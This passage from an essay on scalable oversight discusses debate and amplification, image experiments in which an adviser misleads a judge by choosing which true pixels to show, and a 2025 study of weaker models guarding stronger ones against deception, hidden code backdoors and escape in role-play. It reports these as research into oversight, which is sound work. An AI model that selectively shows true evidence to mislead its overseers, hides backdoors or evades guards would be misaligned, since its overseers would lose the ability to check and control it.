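Christiano had a reply for images, which people also understand by seeing them whole. He had played three rounds of a game, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture that she can't see. It goes roughly like this:

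1. One debater claims that the picture shows a cat, because it has pointy ears.
2. The other disputes the ears, so the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background.
3. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel.
4. The judge looks at that pixel.

A debater who lies about the animal in an image has to keep supporting the lie with simpler false claims, until the judge can check one. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images too, by following the same steps in reverse, from pixels to ears to cats.

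An uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 16 shades of grey takes up about four million bits. If every exchange halves the area in dispute, 20 exchanges narrow it to one pixel, so the judge sees only four bits of the picture. She also hears the claims, so she receives much more than four bits in total. But in amplification, a different copy could handle each step, and nobody would need to follow the whole argument.

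Wei Dai answered that this works only for differences the judge understands explicitly. People can reliably tell two similar-looking people apart in photographs without being able to say how their faces differ. In such a case, an honest debater who says "it's Anna" can't offer a simpler claim that the judge would recognise as a reason. This is the same translation problem as before, which the cat example doesn't solve.

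### Could it compete?

A safe method is of little use if everyone prefers a more capable unsafe one. Hubinger argues that amplification can compete as long as the people involved can always break tasks they can't do into easier ones. Amplification will fall short if some tasks need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. In a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano similarly says that the prospects of amplification and debate depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

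This condition is harder to meet when each person sees only a few words. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Hubinger said he would have liked a low-bandwidth overseer to work but thought it was unlikely to be competitive. He gave no detailed reason, but the likely reasons are the loss of tacit knowledge and the effort of splitting everything so finely. He preferred to filter out strange inputs, and expected the model to take over the splitting from the human fairly early in training. Christiano was undecided. He thought that if amplification worked at all, it was about equally likely to rest on a small core of reasoning that people understood or on a messy core learned from humans.

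In debate, the judge still sees little, but opposing agents choose what she sees. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents this way, with the judge deciding who wins. In the image version, the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random non-black pixels. OpenAI explained that the whole image stands for information beyond human scale, and each pixel for one point in an argument. When two debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

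Long arguments also take a lot of computation to produce. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of computing steps, which no real system could run. They designed debates that the honest debater can win with far fewer steps.

### Misleading a judge with the truth

The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a more demanding version of the pixel experiment. The judge, again a program, sees four of a picture's 36 cells. It recognises 60.6% of handwritten digits when the cells are random and would recognise 99.2% if they were well chosen, so a channel this narrow can in principle carry enough information.

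The post compares debate with a single adviser, who names an answer and picks the cells that best support it. When the judge had trained only on random cells, stronger advisers more often settled on a wrong answer. Across six sets of images, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points as the adviser went from choosing cells at random to choosing them perfectly. Every cell the judge saw was a true part of the picture, so the adviser misled it only by choosing which of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells to show.

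This kind of selection is a serious problem for the idea that showing an overseer less is safer. Checking every small input for attacks wouldn't prevent it, because the same four cells can be fair evidence about one picture and misleading about another. A judge who sees the whole picture can't be misled by selection, though other things might still mislead her.

Adding an opponent prevented most of the decline, but debate never beat an average of the judge's guesses over random cells by as much as three points. When the judges had trained on the kind of evidence they would face, the opponent didn't clearly help. On handwritten digits, these judges reached the right answer 94.4% of the time with a single adviser, 93% to 94% with two-turn debates, and 88% to 89% with four-turn debates. They had learned mostly to believe the adviser, which had reason to be honest because they could catch enough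 of its lies. The results give little support to the hope that an opponent makes up for showing the judge less, though the judges were small image classifiers, which may not be able to use a debate as well as a person could.

### Weak guards against stronger opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They used four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated each model's general ability on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game grows with general ability. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would be expected to score about one point in 11 games.

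The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The guard's job | What the guard sees | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | The debaters' arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | Discussions and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The whole program, without comments | 10.0% |
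| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping, in a role-play | Partial monthly reports | 9.4% |

These figures allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Like a long chain of copies in amplification, this approach fails if any step fails.

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The trend is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than guards, even though the guards could read everything. More capable attackers did better because they wrote more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers tested hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards, so the 10% figure seems to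 depend on extending the fitted lines to stronger attackers.

The games in the table differ in almost every other way besides how much the guards see, so we can't conclude that guards do better when they see less. The guards were also language models rather than people, and Engels and colleagues didn't test whether reading more made them easier to corrupt. Researchers could test this with people by showing one group cases in full and another group the same cases in small pieces, while a capable adviser tries to mislead both.
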